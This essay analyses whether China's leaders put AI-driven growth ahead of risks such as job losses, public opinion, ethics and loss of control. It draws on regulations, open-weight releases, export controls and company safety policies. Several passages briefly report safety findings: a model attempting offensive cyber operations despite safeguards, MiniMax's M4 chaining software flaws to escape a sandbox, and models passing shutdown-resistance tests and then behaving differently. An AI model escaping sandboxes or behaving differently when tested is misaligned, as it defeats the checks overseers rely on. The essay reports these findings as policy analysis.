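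Ethics is the only concern that appears in all seven texts on AI and technology, so it would rank first by frequency alone. But leaders may mention ethics so often because the word is vague enough to fit any speech.

A brief warning can also be urgent. A doctor may spend most of an appointment on a patient's diet and one sentence on a lump that needs testing the next day. The speech in which Xi first warned of technology slipping out of control has the lowest share of text on risk in the table, and the warning takes up four of its roughly 1,690 characters. A cautious drafter may have added those four characters as a matter of routine, or they may have mattered more to Xi than several paragraphs on industrial policy. What officials did afterwards, and what they were willing to give up to do it, is better evidence of priority than the length of the warning.

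## Whether economic growth outranks every risk in practice

In 2023, Chinese regulators made chatbot companies wait for approval, largely to keep forbidden political content out of their products. This contradicts the growth-first reading, which holds that China's leaders name the risks of AI but will not slow the technology for any of them. A weaker version, limited to the risks of job losses and loss of human control, is much harder to dismiss. As of early December 2026, there is no known case in which the state delayed an AI product, or a plan to adopt AI, because it might eliminate jobs or escape human control.

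### The case for growth first

The State Council's August 2025 opinions on its AI Plus programme call for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". The document's clauses on employment have no figures or deadlines, so officials have dated adoption targets but no set limit on how many jobs may be lost in meeting them.

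They also present AI adoption as an achievement. In October 2026 Xinhua reported an adoption rate above 80% across key industries, and the same article included a vice minister's promise to respond to AI's effects on employment. The figure of just over 30% for larger manufacturers probably measures something different. Local officials have their own reasons to hurry. *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years*, a Trivium China (2025) note on the April 2025 session, predicted that overenthusiastic local governments would back local AI companies with little regard for their long-term prospects.

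In March 2026, Shujing He judged that adopting AI had priority over acting early on job losses. She explained to Reuters, in the report carried by Gulf Today, that the emphasis on new jobs left policymakers room to respond if AI later disrupted the labour market more. On this view, the government would adopt AI first and deal with the damage afterwards. During the same legislative session, two executives of state-owned companies said on state television that they expected AI to bring huge restructuring at their firms. State companies traditionally offer the most secure jobs in China, so a leadership determined to protect employment above all else would presumably have protected those jobs first.

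Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made the optimistic case in *People's Daily* that month, writing that AI had not yet replaced jobs on a large scale. He also wanted more "regulatory sandboxes", which let companies try out new products without following some of the usual rules, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao is not one of China's top leaders, but the Party's main newspaper featured his views prominently.

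The best single piece of evidence for growth first is from September 2026, two months after Xi warned of loss of control in Shanghai. Several American AI executives had renewed calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and neither government agreed to slow anything when Xi met Trump in Washington, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

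Rivalry could explain that refusal equally well. A government that believes it is behind will suspect that a joint slowdown would preserve its rival's lead, so Xi could fear runaway AI and still reject a pause proposed by the leading companies. In May, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

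### What "development and security" commits leaders to

Officials usually reply that China pursues development and security together and does not have to choose between them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this position to Xi's 2014 statement that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". The 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to "equal emphasis" on the two.

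In Xi's version, growth and security depend on each other, since a country needs wealth to defend itself and order to grow. Leaders who take this seriously can support neither a general halt to AI nor unrestricted releases by companies. Regulators can cite the formula to justify intervening, and companies and ministries can cite it to object when regulators go too far.

The formula is little help when the aims conflict. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that would make factories much more productive but might also help criminals attack hospital computers. An official could use the formula to defend approving, delaying or refusing the release, because it sets no threshold of risk and no rule about which aim takes priority. Webster thinks there should be some level of danger at which the government would step in, but that the government has not yet decided how to balance the aims.

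For the Party, security also includes independence from foreign technology and strength against the United States, so faster progress in AI can count as a gain in security. A leader who promotes AI for that reason does not see himself as putting growth above security. This weakens the claim that growth comes first as an explanation of leaders' motives, but not as a description of what they do.

### Open models as a test

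Decisions about open models are revealing because nobody can reverse them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, in the same speech where he warned of loss of control, Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China (2026) reported. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July. The government could have stopped the release, so Webster concludes that officials did not see it as an unacceptable risk. Yet American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

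Growth and influence are part of the explanation. Kendra Schaefer wrote in DigiChina's forum that the popularity of Chinese open models gave China a once-in-a-generation chance to make the world dependent on its technology, especially while cheap American alternatives were lacking.

But open weights also serve security as the Party understands it. Cheung and Wang point out that open weights let the government, banks and the army run a model offline on secret data, where no foreign supplier can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model, which softens the effect of American export controls. Xi's support for open source is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that growth comes first.

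Officials may also have thought the danger was small. An engineer at the Chinese AI company Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to use such a model in a way that threatens China. The United States has that power, but it already has stronger models. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans were about six months ahead and would probably run into the worst surprises first, which might give China time to block later releases.

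Observers cannot tell a leader who thinks a risk is small from one who thinks it is large but cares more about growth. The two would act differently only if faced with a model they themselves considered dangerous.

### What the state has made compulsory

Each reading predicts different rules. If order comes first, the strictest rules should cover political content. If jobs come first, employers should face penalties for replacing workers with AI, or officials should be able to block projects that would do so. If loss of control now ranks as high as order and jobs, the most advanced models should have to pass tests for it before release. If growth outranks everything, no rule should delay anything important.

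| Concern | Strongest measure | Who issued it | Does it bind? | Penalty or sanction | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Labour Contract Law, which arbitrators have applied to dismissals blamed on AI | National legislature | Yes, employers | Reinstatement or double severance pay | None |
| Public opinion | Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies | Yes, services open to the public | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service | Yes, chatbots in 2023 |
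| Ethics | Ban on virtual partners for minors, 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Yes, providers | Loss of the market among minors | None, but it bars a product for one age group |
| Loss of control | Expert ethics review of highly autonomous systems for dangerous settings, 2026 | Ten departments led by the industry ministry | Yes, developers | Reviewers can refuse approval | None |

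The strongest protection for jobs is the Labour Contract Law, but the legislature passed it in 2007, so it is not evidence of what today's leaders think about AI. The law makes it more expensive to replace workers with machines but does not prevent it. The October 2026 employment guidelines do reflect current thinking, but they add no penalties. Provincial governments have conveyed a similar message. Hunan's 2025 plan for AI Plus called for assessments of the risk to employment with the aim of "reducing the impact on employment", according to Geopolitechs. This evidence weakens the view that leaders put jobs first, but does not refute it, because the guidelines were only weeks old in early December.

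The rules on public opinion are stricter. The interim measures, which the law firm White & Case describes as China's first specific regulation of generative AI, require companies whose public services could sway opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the authorities had approved a first group of services. Engineering may explain part of the delay, but China let a leading company wait while ChatGPT was winning users around the world. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that growth outranks every risk, and it supports the view that order comes first.

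On ethics, regulators were firmer about children than about other matters. Concordia AI reports that the final regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, but softens several other requirements. According to a University of Cologne analysis, companies must remind users after two hours of continuous use and must not obstruct those who want to leave. They also need a security assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. So regulators will give up some business to protect children, although this market is tiny compared with the industries AI Plus covers.

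The strongest binding rule on loss of control applies only to particular systems, such as an autonomous controller for a chemical plant, and is not a general test for powerful models. The national AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control at length but is not binding.

The courts have begun to treat an AI system's autonomy as a reason for greater care. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, victims of generative AI software must prove that the provider was at fault, not just that they were harmed. But under the official commentary, developers and providers have a heavier duty of care when a system is more autonomous, as Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The standard for robots is even stricter. This could make companies more cautious, but only after someone has been harmed and sued.

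### Limits on the strongest models in late 2026

Developments in 2026 suggest that China is moving towards limits on powerful models. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers: registration for ordinary open-source technology, security assessments and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release for technology central to national security. By early July, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang. None of this had become law by August.

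The government took a partial step on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports. The draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, critical information infrastructure and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban the export of tools that generate malicious code and restrict the export of those that find software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

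The draft is lenient towards open models. Foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites and apps, and open-source releases would get automatic licences, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out, but DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was letting the outflow continue while making clear that it could stop it.

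Chinese authorities gave keeping AI "under human control" as one reason for the proposal. Its design better fits a fear of leaked secrets and foreign misuse, because export rules do not restrict a model's use inside China, where a model that might escape human control would be as dangerous as it would be abroad.

Some companies have gone further than the state. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests every model it plans to publish without the safeguards of its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those safeguards. It then compares the model with existing ones in each area, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*:

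- A model weaker than the best open-weight model can go out once it passes the usual safety assessment.
- A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model, but not the best closed ones, needs further risk analysis, strict safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- A model that matches or beats the best closed models also needs the committee's approval, and DeepSeek will publish its weights only if tests show an adequate margin of safety.

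The state may have influenced this. DeepSeek has an ethics committee approve releases, and the committee is of the kind that the April 2026 rules call for. But DeepSeek set the levels and the margin of safety itself and can change them.

MiniMax has already restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model, after finding that the model could break published cryptographic schemes and chain together software flaws to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The company said it would offer those capabilities only to a limited set of research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. Ma, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes an academic who calls the new restrictions "self-initiated". Officials may have pressed the companies in private, as Chinese regulators often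 do, but there is no public order.

These cases show that Chinese companies will limit or delay a model they consider dangerous, and that state media approve. They give only limited support to the claim that loss of control now ranks with jobs and unrest as a concern, because the government did not order the limits and the main danger was hacking rather than runaway AI.

Published results suggest that Chinese companies still rarely test models for safety before release, or at least keep most of the results private. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

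### Is censorship simply easier?

A defender of the leadership could object that strict content rules reflect what the government is able to enforce more than what it cares about most. Chinese censors have decades of practice. A company can check a chatbot's answers against a list of forbidden subjects, and a regulator can repeat the check in an afternoon. No country has an equally dependable test of whether a model would resist being switched off, because a model can pass the test and then behave differently when it has new tools or instructions.

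China's own testing is also at an early stage. The authorities had only started building a national safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, and the concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). A compulsory test for loss of control might let dangerous models through and make everyone less careful, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the leaders do not care.

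The objection is much weaker for jobs, because the government could make advance notice and an unemployment buffer period compulsory without any new science. It could also order AI companies to publish whatever safety tests they already run, however crude, or to wait a few weeks between launching a model online and releasing its weights. Because these steps are easy, their absence suggests that the leaders are reluctant to burden the industry.

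Censorship is easy for officials partly because the Party has made it a priority and funded it for decades. They have had much less time to learn how to test for runaway AI, which Xi is not known to have named as a danger before 2026, so the next few years will be a fairer measure of how seriously he takes it.

The content rules have also done little to slow economic growth. A model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square can still design a car, and the 2023 measures do not cover AI that a company uses internally without offering it to the public, so a steelmaker can automate its furnaces without asking the internet regulator. The leaders have been willing to delay a chatbot to protect social order, but they have not yet had to choose between order and the use of AI in the factories, banks and hospitals that AI Plus is meant to transform.
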